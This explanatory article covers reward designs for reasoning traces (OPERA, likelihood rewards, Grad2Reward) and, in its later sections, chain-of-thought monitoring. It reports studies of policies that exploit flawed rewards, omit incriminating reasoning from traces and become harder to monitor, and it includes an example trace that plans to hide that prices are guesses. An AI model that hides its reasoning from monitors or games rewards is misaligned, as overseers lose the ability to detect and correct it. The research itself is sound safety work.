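In this invented example, each word is one token. The reference menu has "chicken soup from leftovers" on Tuesday. The careful trace includes a plan to count the roast chicken over two nights, while the careless one only lists some cheap family meals from memory.

| Word of the reference | Probability after the careful trace | Probability after the careless trace |
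|---|---|---|
| chicken | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| soup | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| from | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| leftovers | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| All four words | 0.096 | 0.003 |
| Reward (log-probability) | −2.34 | −5.81 |
| Perplexity | 1.8 | 4.3 |

The careful trace gets the higher reward, although no judge has read it. Some papers instead use *perplexity*, which is e raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token. A lower perplexity means the policy assigns higher probability to the reference.

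For long answers, the logarithm keeps the differences in reward between traces large enough to learn from. Llama 3.2 3B started with an average log-probability of about −1.29 per token on one set of proofs, so a typical 200-token proof would have a probability of around 10⁻¹¹². If the reward were the probability itself, every trace would receive practically zero.

This reward also removes one source of noise, because it doesn't depend on which menu the policy happens to write after a trace.

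### OPERA's rewards for writing

In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used this idea to train policies for creative writing. They first tested whether the trace affects the response by giving Qwen3 8B traces from stronger models. Its creative-writing score on Arena-Hard rose from 25.7 to between 26.3 and 31.8, depending on which model wrote the traces. This is fairly direct evidence that responses depend on traces, though a stronger model's trace may also contain ideas or phrases that the policy can copy.

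Most of OPERA's reward comes from reflection. OPERA splits the trace into steps and calculates the probability of the reference after each one. A step counts as productive if it contains a phrase such as "wait", "but" or "let me think" and makes the reference more probable. The rest of the reward depends on the output's rank among the 16 outputs for the same prompt. The ranking uses the probability of the reference after the policy has read its own trace and response.

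> reward = 0.7 × tanh(productive steps / 2) + 0.3 × share of the other outputs that it beats

The tanh function levels off, so each additional productive step adds less. One step scores 0.46 before weighting, two score 0.76 and four score 0.96. An output with two productive steps that beats 12 of the other 15 outputs gets a reward of 0.77.

Counting reflections can reward a trace for correcting a mistake but not for avoiding it. A trace that suggests satay and then adds "wait, there's a nut allergy" can earn credit for the correction. The careful dinner trace rules out satay immediately, without any such phrase, and earns none for that step. But it could earn credit for noting that a roast chicken is expensive "but the leftovers make a soup", which isn't a correction.

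Before reinforcement learning, the policies learned to imitate 20,000 examples with reflective traces generated with Qwen3 32B. Whenever a trace reached a reflection phrase, the team sampled several continuations and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. Reinforcement learning then lasted only 26 steps, on 1,165 writing prompts and 509 maths problems. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B on four writing tests.

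| Training | HelloBench, completion | HelloBench, generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 37.1 | 65.3 | 75.1 |
| Imitation, steps chosen by perplexity | 38.7 | 42.0 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| Imitation, steps chosen by an LLM judge | 37.3 | 43.8 | 65.8 | 72.1 |
| Imitation, then rubric rewards | 32.5 | 45.1 | 71.5 | 76.4 |
| Imitation, then OPERA's rewards | 38.9 | 49.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
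| OPERA's rewards without imitation | 35.4 | 36.1 | 67.2 | 76.1 |

Choosing steps by perplexity worked better than using a judge on three of the four tests, but that comparison concerned the examples for imitation, not the reward.

OPERA's rewards beat the rubric rewards on all four tests, but the rubric was weak. It applied the same four criteria, including structure and vocabulary, to every writing task. The judge's prompt in the paper contains the reference and the policy's output but not the user's request, so the judge would also have had trouble checking a requirement such as a word limit. The result is therefore poor evidence against rubrics that developers write for each prompt.

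Imitation added an average of 4.0 points across the four tests, and reinforcement learning added another 2.6. About three quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning came from HelloBench's generation test, where the paper reports standard deviations of around 10 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, imitation accounted for about 23 of the 26 points gained across all the benchmarks. Without imitation, training with OPERA's rewards barely changed Qwen3 8B's scores.

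The case for replacing LLM judges still depends on them. LLM judges produced all the writing scores, and the further evidence for the ranking reward is its correlation with GPT-4o's scores (about 0.54 to 0.58 on 50 prompts).

### Traces that shrank to nine tokens

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, got a less encouraging result. They trained 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on two sets of maths problems with short answers, and on two sets of about 50,000 long answers that no program can check: mathematical proofs (NuminaProof) and general requests (Alpaca). For comparison, they used *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the policy learns to predict the reference from the prompt without a reasoning trace.

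Log-probability rewards worked well on maths problems. After training with them, Llama's most likely answer was right on 43.3% of the MATH test, compared with 42.7% after training with a right-or-wrong reward, and its reasoning traces still averaged about 300 tokens. On tasks with long answers, the traces almost disappeared.

| Model and data | Tokens per trace, before and after | Log-probability per token, before | After log-probability rewards | After SFT |
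|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 474, 9.1 | −1.287 | −1.112 | −1.113 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 226, 5.3 | −1.184 | −1.017 | −1.017 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134, 14.2 | −1.349 | −0.940 | −0.938 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84, 16.7 | −1.397 | −0.890 | −0.891 |

The trace lengths include formatting, which takes 5 tokens even in the SFT policies, so the policies had nearly become SFT policies by the time they matched SFT. Each update with this reward has two parts. One makes a trace more likely if the reference is probable after it, and the other directly raises the probability of the reference, as SFT does. Once the trace is almost empty, only the second part has much effect.

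Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial shortening to the starting models. These models predicted the reference better directly after the question than after a trace. Among traces for the same question, longer ones also tended to make the reference less probable, so shorter traces tended to earn higher rewards from the start.

The team tried penalising short traces and drift from the starting model. Both penalties kept the traces longer but made the references less probable. Before starting reinforcement learning, the team also trained Llama to predict reference proofs after its own traces. The traces then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the policy still only matched SFT.

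The researchers don't have a complete explanation. They suggest that a model may do some hidden reasoning while it writes a long answer, which would make a separate trace less useful. More training might also help. They note that JEPO, a related method, beat SFT on long answers when its developers trained for about ten times as long.

Other work suggests that traces need not collapse. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) also rewards traces for making the reference answer more likely on tasks without a verifier, and reports large gains in complex reasoning and resistance to collapse. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes NOVER, which gives a bonus to a shorter trace only if it also lowers the perplexity of the reference answer.

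### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how probable the long references became, which is what SFT optimises, so SFT was a hard baseline to beat. They didn't test whether the policies wrote better responses. Jiang and colleagues did test the responses, and they also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on public datasets without their synthetic traces. Its Creative Writing score fell from 65.3 before training to 28.6, whereas imitating the synthetic examples raised it to 71.9. They conclude that such traces are essential, but the large drop may only mean that the public data suited this model badly. The result doesn't show how OPERA would compare with SFT on good reference answers.

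The policies also differed in their initial reasoning ability. OPERA used 8-billion-parameter models, including Qwen3 8B, which could already reason at length, and then trained the policies by imitation to write reflective traces. The 3-billion-parameter models in the other study weren't reasoning models, and the extra preparation for Llama only trained it to answer after a trace, without improving the traces.

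OPERA's reward discourages short traces too, because an output without a productive reflection can earn at most 0.3. 26 steps may also be too few for traces to shrink much.

The tasks may also matter. Planning probably helps more with a story than with many of the general requests in Alpaca. A proof needs planning too, but it already spells out its reasoning, so a separate trace may add little. The two studies give stronger support for imitating good traces than for likelihood rewards.

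### Is the trace better, or just closer to the reference?

A likelihood reward works only if the reference answer is good and closeness to it is a fair measure of quality. A single reference menu can't represent all the good ones. If the reference has roast chicken on Monday, a trace that carefully plans a week of vegetarian dinners could get a lower reward than a careless trace that happens to mention chicken. *DARL* (2026) notes that rewards from a model's own signals also assume that capable models give consistent outputs and can evaluate them. A small policy may give a good menu a low probability only because the dishes are unfamiliar.

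If two traces lead to the same menus equally often, the policy gives the reference the same probability after either trace, so the log-probability reward is the same for both and doesn't solve the problem of indifference. If the traces lead to different but equally good menus, the reward is higher for whichever trace makes the reference more probable. This might be the careful one, for instance if the reference includes a note about nut warnings, but it needn't be. OPERA's reflection count can separate traces that lead to the same menus, but only by how often they use a reflection phrase and make the reference more probable.

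Piao and Park combine a likelihood reward with separate credit for each token in the trace. They show the policy the correct answer along with the prompt, then compare each token's probability with its probability under the starting model, which doesn't see the answer. Tokens whose probability rises more get more favourable advantages, within limits that keep the adjustment from reversing the direction of training. This raised average accuracy from 31.5% to 34.0% on maths and science benchmarks and from 36.4% to 37.0% on general ones, all of which have checkable answers. For the dinner plan, knowing the reference menu would probably make "chicken" more likely and "vegetarian" less likely, whichever trace was more careful.

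### Spreading one verdict over the tokens

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge but extracts more information from its verdict. The judge reads the conversation, ending with the policy's response, and gives a true-or-false verdict on one rubric criterion at a time. In the main experiments, the judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy.

The method turns a verdict of "true" into token rewards as follows:

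1. Each token of the response enters the judge's network as a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. The method calculates the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to each embedding. This measures how the log-probability would change if the numbers changed slightly.
2. It multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching number in the gradient and adds up the results. The total is an attribution score, which estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict compared with an embedding of zeros.
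3. A softmax function converts the attribution scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
4. Each token receives its share of the criterion's points.

The method repeats this for every criterion that the response meets:

> token reward = (sum over criteria met of points × token's share) / (sum of all positive points)

If a menu contains peanut noodles and the rubric deducts points for nuts, most of the penalty should go to the words that revealed the nuts. But if a cooking time is missing, no token receives a penalty for it, so the method can't show where the time belonged.

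Training then calculates a *return* for each token, which is its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens. To get the token's advantage, it subtracts the mean return of all tokens in the group and divides the result by the standard deviation of those returns. Suppose a group has two menus of equal length, the only criterion is a warning about hidden nuts, and one menu meets it. Each row below counts as one token to keep the example short.

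| Part of the menu with the warning | Attribution score | Token reward | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Wednesday | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | +1.32 |
| Thursday to Sunday | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | +1.10 |
| Total cost | 0 | 0.10 | 0.81 | +0.87 |
| Note about nut warnings | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | +0.65 |

Every part of the other menu gets −0.98. Most of the reward comes from the note, but it has the smallest advantage of the four parts because earlier parts also get credit for what follows. This is common in reinforcement learning because an early choice can make a later success possible. But if both menus included the same note, the formula would give it an advantage of −1.34, and training would make it less likely.

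*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) warns that developers need more than attribution scores to add token-level credit without destabilising GRPO. Its method rescales the token weights to preserve the total advantage.

### Results against a sequence-level reward

Zhang and colleagues compared their method, Grad2Reward, with ordinary GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage. They trained three policies on medical and research questions. Each cell shows the GRPO score, then the Grad2Reward score, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the grader.

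| Policy | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.5, 44.5 | 32.7, 35.5 | 53.1, 55.0 | 41.6, 43.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2, 49.4 | 48.0, 49.8 | 63.2, 63.6 | 41.1, 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8, 51.1 | 56.7, 62.1 | 65.9, 68.9 | 54.5, 56.7 |

Grad2Reward scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 2.8 points on average. With a Mistral model as a second grader, it also scored higher in all 12, by an average of 2.3 points. On the two medical benchmarks, it matched ordinary GRPO's performance in a little over half as many training steps. Using a larger judge made little difference. The smallest policy scored 44.5 on HealthBench with its own starting model as judge and 45.9 with the 30-billion-parameter model.

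The paper's comparison of attribution methods is less convincing than it looks, because the row labelled as ordinary GRPO repeats the untrained policy's scores. The paper reports that using only the size of the gradient, without its direction, also beats ordinary GRPO on every benchmark. Against the trained policy's scores, the two size-based versions do better on RaR-Medicine and ResearchQA but worse on HealthBench and RaR-Science. This suggests that the choice of attribution matters. A control with random token shares would help show how much of the gain comes from attribution and how much from the new advantage calculation.

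Methods for spreading a score over tokens have existed since at least 2024. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes one from that year called RED, which estimates each token's contribution from a reward model's internal representations. RED improved training compared with giving every token equal credit.

### What the attribution can and can't separate

Grad2Reward needs a trustworthy verdict because it only redistributes the points that the judge awards. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller asks about malaria tablets. The trained policy's response names two main types of malaria parasite and says that chloroquine doesn't work against one of them, *Plasmodium falciparum*. It later says that the drug is effective against most strains. Zhang and colleagues call the guidance accurate. If a judge does the same, the method rewards the words that contain the contradiction.

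The attribution also has to be meaningful. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but removing a token is a large change, so the gradient may estimate its effect poorly. The result depends on what the method compares a token with. Grad2Reward uses an embedding of zeros, while *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses a padding token from the reward model's vocabulary.

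Even a correct attribution measures only how much a token influenced the verdict, not whether a different token would have been better. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) tries to address this by estimating how the reward would change if the policy moved in the direction of GRPO's next update.

The policies in these experiments didn't write a separate reasoning trace. If a developer used Grad2Reward on a policy that did, but showed the judge only the menu, the tokens in the trace would have no attribution scores. They would all get the full return because they come before the menu. Two different traces that ended in the same menu would therefore get the same return for every token.

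Showing the judge the whole output would give the trace's tokens their own scores. But a sentence about the nut allergy might get the same high score for matching the wording of a criterion whether or not it affected the policy's choice of dishes.

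## Why do some developers keep the reasoning away from the grader?

Some developers hide reasoning traces from graders because they want to use them for oversight. A *monitor*, usually another language model, reads a trace (also called a chain of thought) and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour. These developers worry that a policy rewarded for good traces will learn to write traces that look good, whether or not they reflect how it arrives at its answers.

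Suppose the reward model favours confident menus, and the policy writes this while planning the dinners:

> The prices are guesses, but a firm total sounds better, so I'll leave that out.

A developer who reads this learns about one fault in the policy and another in the reward model. If a judge lowered the trace's score because of that sentence, the policy could recover the lost reward by telling the parent that the prices are guesses, or by dropping the sentence and keeping the firm total. Dropping the sentence would earn more reward, because the reward model still scores the firm total higher. The menu would then be as misleading as before, and the developer would have lost the evidence. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites five studies in which training against a monitor made traces harder to monitor.

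### Why an ungraded trace can be informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the argument. Its contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, writing in a personal capacity. When only the final response earns a reward, training shapes the reasoning trace only insofar as the trace helps produce a high-scoring response. The trace can therefore contain things that would lose the policy reward if they appeared in its response.

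There are two reasons why a reasoning trace might reveal what a model is doing. The first is necessity. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a long chain of steps that depend on each other has to go through the written text at some point. The second is propensity. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

A policy can probably plan a decent dinner without writing out its reasoning, since the Princeton policies that answered directly did only somewhat worse on chat. Monitoring on tasks like this relies mostly on the policy's propensity to write out its reasoning anyway, which Korbak and colleagues consider less robust than necessity. A reward for traces could easily change what a policy writes when it doesn't need the trace to do the task.

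In its 2025 study, OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 environments. Some changed the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and tested whether a monitor could tell from the trace why the model's behaviour had changed. Others tested whether a monitor could tell which method the model had used, or whether the model's output had a measurable property such as reward hacking. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the traces than with only the actions and final outputs. Longer traces were also easier to monitor.

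One exception was a test of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), where monitorability was very low. This is discouraging for open-ended tasks such as giving advice, where a model has many chances to please the user instead of helping.

### What developers say they do

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of its guidelines is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment.

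OpenAI has since given monitorability a larger role in its decisions. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. In December, the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported an OpenAI proposal for shared limits on AI capability. The criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether developers can monitor the models.

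Not every developer hides the reasoning from the grader. DeepSeek-AI hid R1's trace from the helpfulness scorer but showed it to the harmlessness scorer, a kind of grading OpenAI now advises against. The Princeton group's result with Skywork also supports hiding the trace, but for performance reasons.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers have also graded traces by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's account of one such case. OpenAI built a system to detect such grading, scanned its earlier training runs and found that some graders had seen the policy's traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of outputs. According to the review, Anthropic also accidentally exposed traces in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

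OpenAI concluded that the grading probably had no substantial effect. Seeing the trace didn't measurably change the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected parts of training. The company also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. For example, a policy might mention some undesirable goal in 0.1% of the outputs that the affected grader scores, and the grader might mark down only those. That would be about 15 outputs in a million overall, too few to change the average score noticeably. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently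 because of a multiplication error.) But a frontier training run is so large that the policy might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, even if its traces stayed informative about everything else.

OpenAI ran experiments with deliberate trace grading, and all but one affected more samples than the accidental grading had. The reviewer found this convincing for the properties that OpenAI measured, such as how confident the traces sounded. However, rare mentions of bad intentions might disappear at a different rate. The reviewer estimates that there is perhaps a 3% chance that the accidental grading suppressed something of this kind.

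### Why did Astra become harder to monitor?

Hiding reasoning traces from graders has not been enough to keep monitorability stable at OpenAI. In 2025, the company studied two frontier reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability, but warned that larger runs might differ. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

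OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the system card in which OpenAI also reports a decrease on its standard evaluations.

The safety overview doesn't give a cause for the decline, so it is poor evidence for or against an effect of grading. The architecture is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts Fortune consulted were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning.

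### Ungraded traces can still be misleading

Korbak and colleagues, citing several earlier studies, accept that reasoning traces are an incomplete record, which is one objection to hiding them from the grader. They argue that a monitor that reads the traces can still be useful as one safeguard among several.

Yan and Hewitt show how incomplete an ungraded trace can be. They trained three models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on three tasks. For each task, one copy of each model was trained with a reward that matched the instructions and another with a flawed reward that favoured something else. Neither reward depended on the trace. A monitor then read the instructions and the trace, without the final output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

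The table gives the range across the three models. The monitorability score is the share of traces from the copy with the flawed reward that the monitor flagged, multiplied by the share of traces from the other copy that it correctly did not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags half of all traces at random scores 0.25.

| Instruction | What the flawed reward favoured | Outputs that exploited the flaw | Monitorability score |
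|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.30 to 0.34 |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Preferring Gemini's response to Claude's | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests but not all | 59% to 67% | 0.01 to 0.26 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the flaw. In the word-limit task, the reasoning in the trace was mostly about staying within the limit, while the response could be three times too long. The traces contained almost no useful evidence in the judging task, which is the closest to open-ended work.

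The flawed rewards were extreme, since two directly contradicted the instructions. A reward model that scores long menus slightly too high is a milder case. A monitor that also saw the response could easily catch the broken word limits by counting the words. But it couldn't spot a bias towards Gemini from a single pair of scores, and many faults in open-ended work can't be spotted from one example either. A clean reasoning trace is therefore weak evidence that training has gone well, even if no grader has ever read it.

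This leaves less to protect, which weakens the case for hiding traces but doesn't defeat it. A monitor that catches 18% of a policy's exploits may still alert a developer to a flawed reward, because the same exploit appears in thousands of outputs. After seeing one trace that reveals the exploit, the developer can look for it in the others.

### Grading the response also changes the trace

A second reply is that training can change the trace even if the grader never sees it. The same network weights usually write both the trace and the response, so Korbak and colleagues warn that training responses to score well with a preference model could also put some pressure on traces. If Skywork rewards confident menus, the policy may start writing confident traces too, and the remark about guessed prices could disappear.

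Scoring only the final response also affects the trace more directly, because training makes any trace that leads to a low-scoring response less likely, whatever the trace contains. OpenAI's description of the trace as a private space where a model can think anything without punishment is therefore only partly true, and OpenAI notes that models may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low rewards. For example, if traces that mention guessed prices usually lead to menus with a caveat, and the reward model gives lower scores to responses with caveats, training makes those traces rarer.

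Traces can also influence the reward without a grader reading them. If the people who compare responses can see the traces, the traces may affect which responses they prefer, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preferences. A developer might also read traces to find flaws in the training tasks, fix the flaws and train again. Korbak and colleagues point out that doing this over several runs could also select for models whose traces don't reveal how they exploit the reward.

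Redwood Research thinks that such spillover, along with training new models on the outputs of old ones, may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. It therefore thinks developers shouldn't focus too heavily on keeping traces out of training. Still, hiding the trace from the grader removes one source of pressure, so it is a sensible precaution for developers who rely on monitoring.

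Yan and Hewitt also tried to make traces more informative without grading them. They had a language model look at outputs and their rewards and describe what the reward appeared to favour, then added that description to the policy's prompt during training. The policy began to mention the flaw in its traces, and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

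### Is a bonus different from a penalty?

The strongest warnings are about penalizing undesirable thoughts, whereas the Nankai team's Thinking Checklist Reward gives a bonus to traces that consider what the user needs. Suppose two traces address the allergy and the budget, but one also contains the remark about guessed prices. If the judge follows its checklist strictly, both traces get the same bonus, so removing the remark would not increase it.

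The difference is less clear in practice. A judge might rate the whole trace slightly lower because of the remark. In the OpenAI case, Redwood's reviewer could not rule out that seeing the trace changed a grader's score by one point out of ten about 1% of the time. If the outputs would otherwise tie, that one point could determine the whole advantage.

A bonus can also make the trace less useful as evidence by filling it with considerations that don't affect the response. Suppose the allergy influences half of the menus a policy writes, and the policy mentions it in 90% of the traces for those menus and 10% of the traces for the others. A developer who sees the allergy in a trace can then be 90% confident that it influenced the menu. If a bonus raises those rates of mention to 99% and 80%, the confidence falls to 55%. If the bonus also teaches the policy to consider the allergy in 80% of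 menus, the confidence is 83%. More menus would then be safe for the child, but a mention of the allergy would still be weaker evidence than it was without the bonus.

The danger is probably greatest when the reward for the trace conflicts with the reward for the output. Yan and Hewitt cite work by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) in which traces became less transparent under such a conflict. For the dinner plan, a checklist item about the allergy mostly rewards the same behaviour as the outcome score. An item about uncertain prices would conflict with a reward model that scores firm totals higher, and the policy could satisfy both by discussing the uncertainty in its trace and leaving it out of the menu.

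No published study appears to have measured monitorability after training with a bonus for considering the user's constraints. The Nankai team tested response quality. The nearest evidence is from *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), which shows that rewarding traces doesn't inevitably make them less informative. It argues that developers should train directly for informative traces, and its method focuses on a model's least informative ones. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, including some that had lost it through training against a monitor, and improved models that had not been degraded.

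But that method rewards something different from the checklist. If the aim is for a monitor to predict the menu from the trace, then "I haven't checked the pesto for nuts" is a useful line before a menu with pesto, but a checklist judge would give it a low rating. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also trains models to be easier to monitor, and tests them with three monitors other than the judge used in reinforcement learning. This guards against mistaking traces that score well with one judge for traces that are generally informative. OpenAI has released data and code from its monitorability evaluations, so other teams could run similar tests on policies trained with a checklist.

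Korbak and colleagues don't rule out grading traces. They say it might make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate, which include most open-ended ones. They would accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment. The Nankai bonus fell well short of that, improving the responses of small chat models only modestly. For a model that only plans dinners, losing some monitorability might not matter much. But developers usually train one general model for many purposes, and habits it learns while writing traces for dinner plans could carry over to work where a monitor is an important safeguard.
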